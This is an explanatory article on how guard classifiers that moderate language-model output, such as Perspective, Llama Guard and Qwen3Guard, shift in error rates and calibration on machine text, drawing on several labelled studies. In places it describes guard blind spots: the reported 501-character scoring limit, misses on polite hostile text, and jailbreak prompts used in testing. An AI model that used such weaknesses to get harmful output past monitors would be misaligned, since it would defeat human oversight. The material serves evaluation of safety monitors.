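# Telling without new labels whether a guard classifier's errors have changed on machine-written text

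## Guard classifiers, their scores and the ways their errors can change

A guard classifier is a model that scores a text for harmfulness and flags it when the score passes a threshold. Websites first used such models to moderate readers' comments. Companies that run chatbots now apply them to machine text, meaning text generated by a language model. A guard may block a harmful reply before a user reads it, filter harmful text out of a training set, or count how often a model produces harmful text.

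Every guard flags some acceptable texts and passes some harmful ones. Its developers measure how often it makes each mistake on reference text, a collection of items that people have already labelled harmful or acceptable. For many guards, the reference text consists of human comments. Language models do not write like commenters, so the measured error rates may not hold for their output. People could label a sample of that output, but labelling is slow and expensive, and the labels become outdated when the model changes. Deployers do have plenty of unlabelled output and the guard's scores for it. How much they can learn from these about the guard's errors depends on what has changed between the comments and the machine text.

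### What a guard takes in and returns

The older guards take a short text and return a number. The best known is Perspective API, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit, which scores toxicity between 0 and 1. Its *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. Separate scores cover insults, threats, profanity and a few other attributes. Users choose the threshold, and *Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2023) puts the usual range at 0.5 to 0.7. The score does not depend on who is speaking or what came before. According to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), the service scores only the first 501 characters of an input, which matters little for a comment but a good deal for a chatbot's long reply.

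Newer guards are themselves language models. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, describe the common design. The guard receives an instruction together with either a user's prompt or a prompt and the reply to it. It then writes a verdict, "safe" or "unsafe", and names a category of harm if the verdict is "unsafe". A verdict of this kind is a word, so a numerical score has to come from one step earlier. Before a language model picks a word, it assigns each candidate a raw number called a logit, z. Rescaling the logits of the two verdict words gives

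score = e^z(unsafe) / (e^z(safe) + e^z(unsafe)).

With logits of 2 for "unsafe" and 0 for "safe", the score is 0.88. Some guards have a third verdict. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guard that can also output "controversial", which counts as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode. Switching modes has much the same effect as moving a threshold.

### From comment sections to language models

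Jigsaw launched Perspective in 2017 to help publishers and platforms predict how others in a conversation would perceive a comment. Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI* reports that more than 1,000 partners have used it, in 18 languages and almost two billion times a day.

In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) also wanted to score far more text than people could read, at least 80 gigabytes, so they used Perspective. Its training data came from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites. They gave five language models 100,000 sentence openings from the web and counted how often Perspective scored the continuations 0.5 or more.

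Two years later HELM, a broad benchmark from *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), also used Perspective, this time on 30 models. HELM defines a model's toxicity as the share of its generations that Perspective labels toxic. In an example the paper uses to show the arithmetic, one completion out of three gets that label, so toxicity is 1/3. That completion calls a man the "son of an immigrant grocer", which few readers would find toxic. HELM's figure therefore counts everything Perspective flags, including what it flags by mistake. HELM's developers knew this, and preferred Perspective to newer detectors because researchers had already examined its limitations closely. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) reports that *RealToxicityPrompts* uses Perspective's score for a whole text while HELM uses its score for the first section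 of one, so the two benchmarks' results may not be on the same scale.

The practice spread widely. Among 241 papers that use or study Perspective, Hartmann and colleagues found 61 that evaluate language models with it and 29 that filter training data with it. Companies did the same. In Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023), Lucy Vasserman, who led engineering at Jigsaw, named Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic as users. *aiXamine* (2025), a suite of safety tests, still marked a completion unsafe when Perspective scored it above 0.5.

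The open classifier Detoxify was trained on data from three public competitions run by Jigsaw. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) reports a correlation of 0.85 between its scores and Perspective's on tweets. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier on CivilComments, a public collection of comments with toxicity ratings. It reached 96.8% accuracy on held-out comments, and they then used it to filter a language model's output. Their system drew up to four continuations and stopped at the first that scored below 0.01. If none did, it kept the lowest-scoring one. The paper cautions that toxicity classifiers, when applied to model output, work "outside their training domain and intended use case".

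### The position in December 2026

Perspective closes on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to evolving AI capabilities and lower demand for a standalone tool, and offers no direct help with migration. From January, nobody will be able to run Perspective on new text to score it or to check the scores. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets. These will help people compare old results, but they cannot include scores for the output of future models. Detoxify and the classifiers built on CivilComments remain available, and they too were built from human comments.

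Many newer guards were trained partly on conversations with language models. Replies make up 58.8% of Qwen3Guard's 1.19 million training samples. Safety-trained models rarely write anything unsafe, so its developers used base models, which have not had that training, to produce the unsafe replies. They also added written reasoning from models such as DeepSeek-R1. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning models, lists 2.8 million samples for the more recent YuFeng-XGuard. Guards now also judge more kinds of input. *UniGuard* (2026) compares guards for prompts and replies with one that judges the step-by-step records of AI agents, and reports calibration along with accuracy.

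This narrows the gap between reference text and machine text but doesn't close it permanently, because the training replies come from particular models. *Granite Guardian* (2024) reports that in the first phase of human labelling for IBM's guard, annotators worked on 7,000 pairs of prompt and reply, with all the replies written by just three models. A deployer who puts a fourth model behind the guard must again ask whether the guard's errors have changed. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle* (2025) provides evidence that the choice of generator matters. It tested how often a guard's verdict on a reply flips when retrieved documents are added to the context. Eight models answered the same 6,795 harmful queries, and the flip rate depended on which model had written the reply. Replies from Gemma 7B gave the fewest flips with two versions of Llama Guard, Meta's guard, and the most with another model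 used as a guard. So no generator is easy or hard for every guard to judge, and a deployer cannot assume that a result for one guard holds for another.

### Error rates, precision and calibration

In an invented example, a guard sorts texts into low, middle and high score bins and flags those in the high bin. On reference text, 85% of acceptable texts fall in the low bin, 10% in the middle and 5% in the high bin. Of the harmful texts, 10% fall in the low bin, 10% in the middle and 80% in the high bin.

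Prevalence, π, is the share of all texts that are truly harmful; here it is 8%. The false alarm rate, a, is the share of acceptable texts that the guard flags, 5%. The miss rate, m, is the share of harmful texts that the guard passes, 20%, which leaves a detection rate of 1 − m, or 80%. The flag rate is the share of all texts that the guard flags, rightly or wrongly:

flag rate = π(1 − m) + (1 − π)a = 0.08 × 0.80 + 0.92 × 0.05 = 0.11.

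Precision is the share of flagged texts that are truly harmful:

precision = π(1 − m) / flag rate = 0.064 / 0.11 = 0.58.

Acceptable texts outnumber harmful ones by more than eleven to one, so the guard's precision is only 58% even though it flags just one acceptable text in twenty. Of these quantities, a deployer without labels can observe only the flag rate and the finer breakdown of texts by bin (79%, 10% and 11%).

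A guard is calibrated if 70% of the texts it scores 0.7 are harmful, and likewise for every other score. In the example, 1% of low-bin texts are harmful, 8% of middle-bin texts and 58% of high-bin texts. If the guard gives texts in those bins scores of 0.01, 0.08 and 0.58, it is perfectly calibrated on the reference text. Calibration drift is a change in the fraction of texts at each score that are harmful between one body of text and another.

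The usual summary is expected calibration error, or ECE. It works with the guard's confidence in its own verdict: a 1% chance of harm in the low bin becomes 99% confidence that the text is acceptable. With n_k of the N texts in bin k,

ECE = Σ_k (n_k / N) × |accuracy_k − confidence_k|.

Liu and colleagues regard an ECE above 10% as poor calibration, and all nine guards they tested exceeded that on average. ECE also varied with the model that wrote the replies. For the first Llama Guard, it ranged from 10.5% on replies from Llama 2 to 49.4% on replies from Solar.

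### Whether a Perspective score is a probability

Researchers who use Perspective disagree about what its score means. Gehman and colleagues read it as the probability that a text is toxic, because Jigsaw adjusts the raw scores by isotonic regression, which replaces scores with observed frequencies while keeping their order. Welbl and colleagues also call the score calibrated, and warn that a score of 0.7 means more certainty than 0.5 that a text is toxic, not that the text is more toxic. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* takes a score of 0.8 to mean that around 80% of users would judge the content toxic.

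Hartmann and colleagues call the output uncalibrated. They report that Jigsaw, according to its technical documentation, normalises scores against a dataset that is half toxic and half non-toxic, a mixture found on no real website. Liu and colleagues left moderation services of this type out of their calibration tests because the scores do not simply translate into probabilities. In an early description, Conversation AI, the research initiative behind the models, refers only to similarity to comments that people have called toxic. Nogara and colleagues write that the score has no meaning in absolute terms, but later in the same paper they call it an estimated probability.

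Much of this disagreement disappears once we specify which texts the calibration refers to. Isotonic regression fits scores to the frequencies in one collection. If half of that collection is toxic, a score of 0.7 can be accurate there and far too high where toxicity is rarer. Bayes' rule gives the size of the error. The odds that a text is toxic before seeing the score, multiplied by the score's likelihood ratio, equal the odds after seeing it. A probability of 0.7 is odds of 7 to 3. In a balanced collection the prior odds are 1 to 1, so the likelihood ratio must be 7/3. At a prevalence of 8% the prior odds are 8 to 92, so the same ratio gives odds of about 0.2, or a 17% probability that the text is toxic.

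Measurements on real comments are close to that. In *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020) sampled 1,000 tweets addressed to candidates in the UK's 2017 general election, taking 50 from each 0.05-wide band of Perspective scores. Five annotators labelled all of the tweets. A tweet with a score of about 0.7 had only about a 0.2 probability of being toxic. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) used a different sample of comments and found no score band in which toxic comments outnumbered benign ones, based on participants' ratings.

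The match with the 17% is only suggestive, because Vidgen and colleagues do not give the prevalence of toxicity in the full stream of tweets. Their annotators also applied very different standards. The strictest found 103 toxic tweets in the sample and the most lenient found 12, and a lenient panel would lower the curve whatever the prevalence. Under either explanation, the score ranked tweets well, with a randomly chosen toxic tweet outscoring a randomly chosen non-toxic one about 90% of the time, but it failed as a probability. A deployer can reasonably trust Perspective's ranking, but not its scores as probabilities on text where nobody has checked them. Jigsaw may never have intended the scores to work as probabilities, since Vidgen and colleagues understand its calibration as mainly meant to keep 0.8 a useful cutoff from one version of the model to the next.

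### What can change between comments and machine text

Prevalence is only one of the things that can differ between two bodies of text.

Under label shift, prevalence changes, but the distribution of texts within the harmful class and within the acceptable class stays the same. For example, if "You are an idiot" is a typical harmful comment, a chatbot that produces insults of this sort in one reply out of a thousand, instead of one out of twelve, shows label shift. It is reasonable to expect some fall in prevalence in ordinary chatbot use, because *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* found very little toxicity in its realistic tasks, at least according to Perspective's flags.

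Under class-conditional shift, the harmful texts or the acceptable texts themselves change. A language model may write "People from that region are, on the whole, less suited to positions of trust" where a commenter would have used a slur. The sentence is harmful but polite, so a guard trained on comments may miss it if it relies on rude words. Acceptable texts can also change, for instance when a model declines a request and repeats the abusive phrase it was asked to write.

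Covariate shift means the mix of texts changes while the probability that any given text is harmful stays the same. For example, "Kill the child process before you restart the parent" is harmless technical advice wherever it appears, but such sentences are rare in comments on news articles and common in a coding assistant's output.

Finally, the standard of harm can change even when the text stays the same. "I'd just stop taking the tablets if they make you feel sick" is one stranger's opinion in a forum but dangerous advice from a health assistant. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* makes the general point that norms for language technology need not match those for people, because the effect of an utterance depends on who or what produced it. A guard that receives only the sentence returns the same score in both settings, so a "safe" verdict that was correct for the forum is a miss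 for the health assistant.

These categories overlap, and covariate shift is less reassuring than its definition suggests. Under covariate shift, the correct label for any given text stays the same, but a deployer works with scores, and many different texts share one score. If the guard gives the child-process sentence a high score because of the word "kill", then more sentences like it mean more false alarms, even though their correct labels haven't changed. The coding assistant is then a case of both covariate shift and class-conditional shift.

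### What label shift leaves alone

Pure label shift is the easiest case because it doesn't change the guard's false alarm and miss rates. The false alarm rate is computed only over acceptable texts, and the miss rate only over harmful texts. Under pure label shift, the distribution within each group stays the same, so a fixed guard puts the same share of each group in each bin, whatever the groups' sizes. Precision and calibration depend on texts from both groups, so they change with prevalence. The table shows the running example at its original prevalence of 8% and at 2%.

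| Score bin | Share of acceptable texts | Share of harmful texts | Share of all texts, prevalence 8% | Harmful within bin, prevalence 8% | Share of all texts, prevalence 2% | Harmful within bin, prevalence 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 85% | 10% | 79% | 1.0% | 83.5% | 0.2% |
| Middle | 10% | 10% | 10% | 8% | 10% | 2% |
| High (flagged) | 5% | 80% | 11% | 58% | 6.5% | 25% |

The flag rate falls from 11% to 6.5% and precision from 58% to 25%. Three in four flags are now mistakes, even though the guard still flags 5% of acceptable texts and 80% of harmful ones. The odds calculation from Perspective's case gives the same answer. A harmful text is still 16 times as likely as an acceptable one to land in the high bin (80% against 5%), but the prior odds that a text is harmful fall from 8:92 to 2:98.

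If the guard still assigns 58% to its high bin, it now overstates the chance of harm there by 34 percentage points. The ECE rises only from zero to 3.4%, because the high bin holds few texts and the two crowded bins are only slightly off. An operator who looked only at the ECE would call the guard well calibrated even though most of its flags were wrong.

The prevalence of unsafe text in the training data also affects a guard. Qwen3Guard's developers began with equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples. When they doubled the proportion of safe examples, the resulting model was more permissive and classified as safe some borderline test texts that the earlier model had classified as unsafe. Such retraining changes the guard's false alarm and miss rates, whereas a change in the prevalence of unsafe incoming text would not.

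## What labelled studies show about guard errors on machine text

A guard's false alarm and miss rates would be the same on comments and machine text if the two differed only in prevalence. A few research groups have checked this directly by having people label machine text. Their texts come from models that are now several generations old, so the exact error rates are out of date. The mistakes behind those rates are more informative, because guards trained on similar comments are still in use.

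### Precision after toxicity reduction

Welbl and colleagues asked whether methods that lower a model's Perspective scores also make its output less toxic to human readers. They tried three methods, alone and in combination, on a language model with 1.4 billion parameters. They removed high-scoring documents from its training data, filtered its output with their CivilComments classifier, and steered its generation with a small toxicity predictor. For each version of the model, at least three annotators rated each of 300 continuations. Detoxification made high Perspective scores rare, so the researchers oversampled high-scoring continuations and reweighted the averages to compensate.

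On average, human ratings fell along with Perspective's scores, so the detoxification methods did reduce toxicity. But among continuations that scored above 0.75, annotators found far fewer toxic ones than expected from the scores, and the gap widened as the detoxification became stronger. With the strongest methods, most of these high-scoring continuations were false alarms. With the original model, the chance that annotators called a continuation toxic rose with its score. The paper plots both results but doesn't state the exact shares in its text.

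This is a fall in precision, which a drop in prevalence can cause by itself. Detoxification is meant to lower prevalence, so some loss of precision was bound to follow. Selection lowers precision further. If a continuation passes the CivilComments filter and still gets a high Perspective score, the two classifiers disagree on it, and such texts will include a large share of Perspective's mistakes. Anyone who screens output with one guard and measures what is left with another will see the same effect.

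The mistakes can be crude. Welbl and colleagues list seven continuations that scored between 0.81 and 0.95 after both the training data and the output had been filtered. Most are false alarms, including a description of a Belgian-style beer and an advertisement for double bass lessons. Five of the seven contain a word that begins with the letters of an ethnic slur: "spiciness" (in two of them), "spiciest", "spiccato" and an invented species name, "spiculatus". This fragment most likely raised their scores.

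The same study has some evidence of a change in errors that prevalence cannot explain. The researchers prompted the models with tweets in African-American English and in White-aligned English. After the strictest filtering of the training data, 22% of the African-American English prompts drew at least one continuation that Perspective scored above 0.5, against 14% of the White-aligned prompts. Human ratings of 100 continuations from each group showed no such gap, with average toxicity of 0.02 for African-American English prompts and 0.04 for White-aligned prompts, and standard errors about as large as the averages. If people find two sets of text equally toxic and a guard flags more of one, its error rates differ between them. The samples are too small to be conclusive, but a deployer should expect a guard's false alarm rate to depend on what users write as well as on which model replies.

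### False alarms on GPT-4 text

*HATEBENCH* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) provides a much clearer case of changed error rates. The researchers asked six language models to say something positive, neutral or negative about each of 34 identity groups, first in the models' normal state and again with two jailbreak prompts, which are instructions designed to get a model past its safety training. Three of the researchers labelled the 11,016 outputs. Removing 3,178 refusals left 3,641 hateful texts and 4,197 acceptable ones.

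They ran eight detectors on these texts and on a collection of human comments. For Perspective, they used the identity-attack score, which is closer to hate speech than the general toxicity score. Their main measure is macro-averaged F1, which is the mean of the F1 scores for hateful and acceptable texts. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate. Four of the detectors show the range of results.

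| Detector | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | OPT | Human comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective (identity attack) | 0.878 | 0.621 | 0.715 | 0.679 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.905 | 0.658 | 0.726 | 0.632 |
| Detoxify (original) | 0.782 | 0.598 | 0.741 | 0.595 |
| TweetHate | 0.840 | 0.824 | 0.731 | 0.742 |

Machine text is evidently not always harder to classify than human text. Perspective did much better on GPT-3.5 text than on human comments, but somewhat worse on GPT-4 text.

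F1 depends on prevalence, which differed a lot between the models: 72% of the GPT-3.5 texts were hateful and 31% of the GPT-4 texts. But the paper gives enough figures to separate this effect from a change in the guard's errors. Perspective's false alarm rate was 18.5% on acceptable GPT-3.5 texts and 53.7% on acceptable GPT-4 texts. The miss rates can be calculated from the class counts, false alarms and F1 scores. For GPT-3.5, 78 false alarms among 422 acceptable texts and an F1 of 0.878 imply about 69 misses among 1,079 hateful texts, or 6%. For GPT-4, 390 false alarms among 726 acceptable texts and an F1 of 0.621 imply about seven misses among 321 hateful texts, or 2%.

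Perspective caught slightly more of the hateful texts from GPT-4 than from GPT-3.5, but it wrongly flagged over half of the acceptable GPT-4 texts. If prevalence had changed but both error rates had stayed at their GPT-3.5 values, its F1 would have been about 0.84. Nearly all of the fall to 0.621 therefore comes from class-conditional shift in the acceptable texts.

The comparison between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is reasonably fair, since both models answered the same prompts and the same people labelled the results. The comparison with human text is much weaker. The human comments come from Reddit, Twitter and YouTube, and more than 11,000 crowdworkers labelled them, whereas three specialists labelled the machine text. Shen and colleagues do not report what share of the human comments is hateful. Half of the prompts for the machine text asked for something negative and half for something positive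 or neutral. A detector that can tell requested abuse from requested praise will do well on such text, but real comments include plenty of sarcasm, grumbling and half-insults that fall in between. Perspective's scores of 0.878 and 0.679 show that one collection was easier than the other, but they are little evidence about human and machine writing in general.

The subject on which Perspective did worse also changed. Its F1 on human comments was 0.804 for texts about gay people and 0.757 for texts about straight people, but on machine text it was 0.667 for gay people and 0.834 for straight people. The overall F1 could stay the same despite such a shift.

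Perspective also changed from year to year. Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw retrained it without version numbers. When other researchers rescored the prompts in *RealToxicityPrompts* with a later version, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 from non-toxic to toxic. Results from 2021 and 2025 may therefore describe different versions of Perspective.

### Misses on hostile but polite text

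Zheng, Shi and colleagues (2023) found the opposite failure in *An Invariant Learning Characterization of Controlled Text Generation*. They trained BERT, an early language model that researchers often adapt for classification, on a sample of CivilComments and tested it on two sets of GPT-3 text, each with about 1,000 items. For one set, GPT-3 continued sentence openings from *RealToxicityPrompts*. For the other, which they call personification, GPT-3 had to write what someone in a given profession said during a heated conversation about politics, religion, sport or relationships. Three crowdworkers labelled each text.

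The guard's ECE (the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy) was 0.10 on the *RealToxicityPrompts* continuations and 0.31 on the personification texts. Its F1 was 0.54 on the continuations and 0.16 on the personification texts. These are averages over five training runs, and the ECE varied by about 0.01 between runs.

The paper does not report the guard's ECE on held-out comments, so it cannot show how much worse the guard's calibration is on GPT-3 text than on comments. The accuracy that Welbl and colleagues measured on held-out comments cannot replace that figure, because it belongs to a different classifier and does not measure calibration. Zheng and colleagues do show that the same guard can be three times as badly calibrated on one set of machine text as on another, so a single ECE for "GPT-3 output" would have little meaning. The reason for the difference is less certain,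 because the two sets use different prompts and versions of GPT-3, and the paper does not give the prevalence of toxicity in either.

Their printed examples suggest that misses were a large part of the problem, at least for Perspective. Annotators judged five of the ten printed personification texts toxic, and Perspective scored all five below 0.5. One of these, in which a librarian tells someone that their religious beliefs are misguided and harmful to society, is insulting but contains no rude word, and it scored 0.11. Ten examples chosen for print are only an illustration, but Perspective also agreed less with the annotators on the full set of personification texts. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.15 on that set and 0.36 on the *RealToxicityPrompts* continuations.

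The annotators' agreement with each other suggests that the personification texts were easier to label than the continuations. Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure that can handle several annotators, was 0.72 on the personification texts and only 0.36 on the continuations. In *HATEBENCH*, labellers agreed more closely on GPT-4 text than on any other model's, with an alpha of 0.961, and Perspective did worst on that text. In both studies, the guard failed most on text that people found comparatively easy. A deployer who finds the right labels obvious in a sample therefore can't infer that the guard will get them right.

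### Guards built for chatbots

The guards discussed so far were trained mostly on comments and posts. Liu and colleagues tested guards built for chatbots. They collected ten models' replies to jailbreak prompts and measured the calibration of nine guards on each model's replies separately. The table gives the ECE, in percent, for four of the guards.

| Model that wrote the replies | Number of replies | Llama Guard | Llama Guard 3 | Aegis Defensive | WildGuard |
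|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan2 | 64 | 26.9 | 33.7 | 35.5 | 22.1 |
| Qwen | 62 | 23.0 | 17.1 | 27.1 | 9.2 |
| Solar | 45 | 49.4 | 31.0 | 22.2 | 15.5 |
| Llama 2 | 69 | 10.5 | 27.4 | 40.8 | 17.0 |
| Vicuna | 68 | 28.0 | 20.5 | 34.0 | 11.2 |
| Orca 2 | 65 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 33.9 | 20.1 |
| Koala | 59 | 27.4 | 36.5 | 31.3 | 37.3 |
| OpenChat | 38 | 40.3 | 34.2 | 30.9 | 25.4 |
| Starling | 37 | 46.3 | 27.6 | 27.8 | 18.6 |
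| Zephyr | 33 | 38.5 | 23.1 | 30.9 | 21.3 |

With so few replies, chance alone can raise ECE well above zero even for a perfectly calibrated guard, because ECE adds up absolute gaps and chance deviations never cancel. Liu and colleagues used 15 bins, but only eight can be filled because a guard's confidence in its own verdict is at least 50%. If 45 replies were spread evenly over those eight bins, a perfectly calibrated guard would show an ECE of about 13% by chance. If nearly all the confidences were close to 97%, the figure would be about 2%. Most of these guards are very confident most of the time, so the noise is probably closer to 2% than 13%, but differences of five or ten points between cells still deserve little trust.

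Sampling noise is unlikely to explain the largest gaps. With 45 replies, the standard error of a guard's accuracy is at most 7.5 percentage points, while Llama Guard's ECE differs by 39 points between Llama 2 and Solar. MD-Judge, one of the five guards left out of the table, has an average ECE of 21.2% over the ten subsets but 12.9% when they are pooled. Pooling reduces the noise, but it also lets overconfidence on one model's replies offset underconfidence on another's, so the lower figure could understate the guard's ECE on any particular model's replies.

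Liu and colleagues suggest that guards trained on replies from a single source generalise poorly. Llama Guard was trained on replies from internal Llama models, which would fit its low ECE on Llama 2. The prevalence of harmful replies could also explain the result, because Llama 2 had extensive safety training and probably refused most of the jailbreak prompts. A guard that tends to answer "safe" with high confidence would then usually be right, and one that tends to answer "unsafe" would usually be wrong. Consistent with this, Llama Guard had its best ECE on Llama 2's replies, while Aegis Defensive, which leans towards "unsafe", had its worst. Eight of the nine guards also had their lowest F1 on these replies, as one would expect if few of them were harmful. The paper does not give the number of harmful replies in each subset, so either explanation may be right, or both may be in part.

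The most recent measurements come from *Safety-Flag* (Hu, September 2026). This benchmark draws about 200 items from each of seven existing safety datasets, half of them harmful, and compares four dedicated guards with six general-purpose language models instructed to moderate. Hu left one dataset, on everyday moral judgements, out of the guards' results because it falls outside their task. On data that did not overlap with their known training sets, the guards had an average ECE of 0.13, against 0.205 for the general-purpose models. All four guards also had lower false alarm rates than the general-purpose average of 33%.

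The tradeoff was that Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so many of its misses reflect a narrower definition of harm than the one in the datasets. It would still let those texts through for a deployer with a broader definition. Among the general-purpose models, OLMo-2-7B had one of the lowest ECEs (0.127) but missed 54% of harmful items, which is a good reason not to choose a guard on calibration alone.

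*Safety-Flag* is new, but its four guards date from 2024, so it leaves out newer ones such as Qwen3Guard, and its source datasets appeared between 2021 and 2024. Most of its items are user prompts. Only one dataset consists of prompts with a model's replies, and another contains machine-written statements about social groups. This mix may make the guards look better calibrated than they would on replies. Liu and colleagues tested six guards on both tasks across public benchmarks, and four of them had a higher average ECE on replies than on prompts. Llama Guard 3, for example, averaged 24.0% on replies and 16.1% on prompts. The ECE of 0.13 is thus a reasonable estimate for 2024 guards on a balanced set made up mainly of prompts, but a poor guide to how a guard will do on the replies of a 2026 model.

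### Grammar as a false cue

Researchers have proposed several reasons for these changed errors, but the evidence for them is very uneven. Zheng and colleagues suggest that abusive forum comments may contain more grammatical mistakes than civil ones. If so, a guard could learn to treat bad grammar as a sign of toxicity. Language models write grammatically even when the content is harmful, so the guard would pass their harmful text because it is well written.

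To test whether a guard can learn such a cue, they had GPT-3 rewrite the toxic comments in a training set with added grammatical mistakes. Those comments then averaged 6.1 errors each, against 1.8 for the others. In the test set, they added the mistakes to the non-toxic comments instead. They also flipped a quarter of the labels to make the true signs of toxicity less reliable and grammar more useful by comparison. The resulting guard had learned to detect bad grammar and almost nothing else, so it was right on only 6% of the test comments, with an ECE of 0.68.

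The experiment shows that a guard will use grammar if grammar predicts the labels strongly enough in the training data. It does not measure how strongly the two are linked in ordinary comments. If grammar were the main problem on real machine text, guards should miss more harmful texts and raise fewer false alarms. The personification examples fit that prediction, but Perspective's results on GPT-4 text contradict it, with very few misses and a great many false alarms. Grammar may account for some misses, but it cannot explain guard errors on machine text in general.

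### Swearing and identity words in acceptable text

Profanity explains the GPT-4 results much better. Shen and colleagues found swear words in 53% of GPT-4's acceptable texts and 17% of GPT-3.5's. Some of these texts are compliments with a swear word added for emphasis. A guard that relies on rude words will flag them and still catch hateful texts that contain the same words, which matches Perspective's results. Hartmann and colleagues quote a warning in Detoxify's documentation that it scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author".

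Shen and colleagues also point out that GPT-4's texts are harder to read and use a wider vocabulary, which might confuse a detector. That may be true, but confusion should produce misses as well as false alarms, and Perspective hardly missed anything. Their conclusion that detectors struggle with newer models may be too broad, because both jailbreak prompts included an instruction to use more than two swear words in every sentence. GPT-4 may simply have followed this instruction more faithfully than GPT-3.5. If so, the false alarm rate of 54% is far too pessimistic for ordinary use, where chatbots rarely swear. The weakness also varies between guards, since TweetHate's F1 fell only from 0.840 to 0.824.

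Identity words have a similar effect. In the study by Welbl and colleagues, the word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of all the original model's continuations and in 4.1% of those that Perspective scored above 0.5. For the model trained on the most strictly filtered data, it appeared in 30.2% of the high-scoring continuations. One of the researchers read 50 of these and judged 34% toxic, 32% false alarms and the rest unclear. *HATEBENCH* tested the influence of words more directly by replacing one word at a time in 1,000 texts and recording how much each detector's score changed. "Gay" had the largest influence on the scores from Perspective, OpenAI's Moderation and TweetHate.

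An identity word is a useful clue to abuse in a comment section where people mostly use it in insults, but it is misleading when a chatbot mentions the same group in a history lesson or in advice to a worried parent. A deployer can look for signs of this cause without labels by counting how often swear words and identity words occur in the flagged outputs and comparing that with the reference text. A large increase shows where to look first, though it doesn't prove that the flags are wrong.

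### Length and the 501-character limit

Perspective reportedly scores only the first 501 characters of a text, roughly 80 to 90 English words. Harm after that point cannot affect the score, so a long reply that begins with harmless background and ends with abuse will pass. Hartmann and colleagues take the figure from an earlier study and note that the limit does not appear in Perspective's published documentation.

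None of these labelled studies isolates the effect of Perspective's length cut-off, so how many errors it causes in practice is unknown. In *HATEBENCH*, Perspective's F1 was lower on text from Dolly2 and OPT than on text from most of the other models, and these two wrote longer texts, averaging 107 and 84 words against about 50 for the others. But OpenAI's Moderation and TweetHate also did worse on these two models, and human labellers agreed less (0.714 for Dolly2 and 0.610 for OPT). Text that is unclear to everybody would explain all of this without any cut-off. At least until Perspective closes, a tester could check the cut-off without labels by appending an obvious insult to a long harmless reply and seeing whether the score changes.

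Very short texts are also hard to judge. The standard *RealToxicityPrompts* procedure cuts each continuation after 20 tokens, the word pieces in which language models write. Welbl and colleagues point out that this leaves too little context and can slice through a word, leaving an obscene fragment such as "ass" at the end. They therefore allowed up to 100 tokens and dropped incomplete sentences. For continuations of toxic prompts, Perspective's scores agreed poorly with human ratings below 50 words and better above that length. For non-toxic prompts, length made little difference. The longest texts they tested only reach about the length at which Perspective's limit begins to matter.

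### Refusals that repeat the request

A model that declines a harmful request often repeats part of it, and a guard may flag the refusal because of the repeated words. This is probably the most important untested cause, because refusals are common in the output of safety-trained models. In *HATEBENCH*, GPT-4 refused 789 of 1,836 times, or 43%, even though two of every three runs used a jailbreak prompt. Shen and colleagues excluded all refusals before they measured accuracy. Their false alarm rates therefore leave out the most typical form of acceptable text, and a deployer's true rate could be much higher or lower depending on how the guard handles refusals.

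Related evidence suggests that repeating offensive language could cause false alarms. In one text from Zheng and colleagues, GPT-3 completes a quoted obscenity about two politicians and then has the narrator say they were appalled to hear it. Perspective scored it 0.60, but the annotators judged it non-toxic. Another text, which reports a friend saying that a man looked like an idiot, scored 0.64 and was also judged non-toxic. Hartmann and colleagues cite research in which Perspective labelled counterspeech (replies that object to hateful language) as hateful. Human annotators can also find quotation difficult to judge. Those in Welbl and colleagues' study were unsure whether to rate quoted abuse as toxic when the writer disagreed with it.

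Guards that read the prompt along with the reply have a further weakness, since the prompt can evidently distort their verdict on the reply. Liu and colleagues replaced the reply with a single blank space after 100 safe prompts and 100 unsafe ones. A blank reply cannot be harmful, so the guard should classify it as "safe" every time. Three versions of Llama Guard gave "safe" an average probability of 62% to 63% after safe prompts and only 16% to 29% after unsafe ones. A refusal is also a harmless reply to a harmful prompt, so the same tendency could cause false alarms on refusals. It may not, since these guards were presumably trained on many real refusals and few blank replies. This would be easy to test, because refusals are easy to collect and nearly all of them deserve the label "acceptable".

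### Attempts to correct the scores without labels

Zheng and colleagues tested training methods meant to make a guard ignore false cues such as grammar. These methods divide the training comments into groups and penalise the guard for relying on patterns that hold in only some groups. When the researchers chose the strength of the penalty using comments alone, none of the methods clearly improved the guard on GPT-3 text. When they chose it using labelled GPT-3 text, which a deployer lacks, the best method cut the ECE on the personification set from 0.32 to 0.21.

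Liu and colleagues tested corrections that adjust the guard's scores without changing the guard, two of which need no labels. One of these, contextual calibration, gives the guard a blank input, treats the resulting scores as its built-in bias, and divides its scores on real inputs by them. In the jailbreak tests, it lowered the average ECE on prompts from 54.0% to 43.3% but raised it on replies from 20.3% to 24.6%.

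Batch calibration is closer to a deployer's situation, because it learns from unlabelled texts of the kind the guard will face. It averages the guard's scores over a batch of them and adjusts each score by that average:

corrected odds of "unsafe" = original odds × (average score for "safe" / average score for "unsafe").

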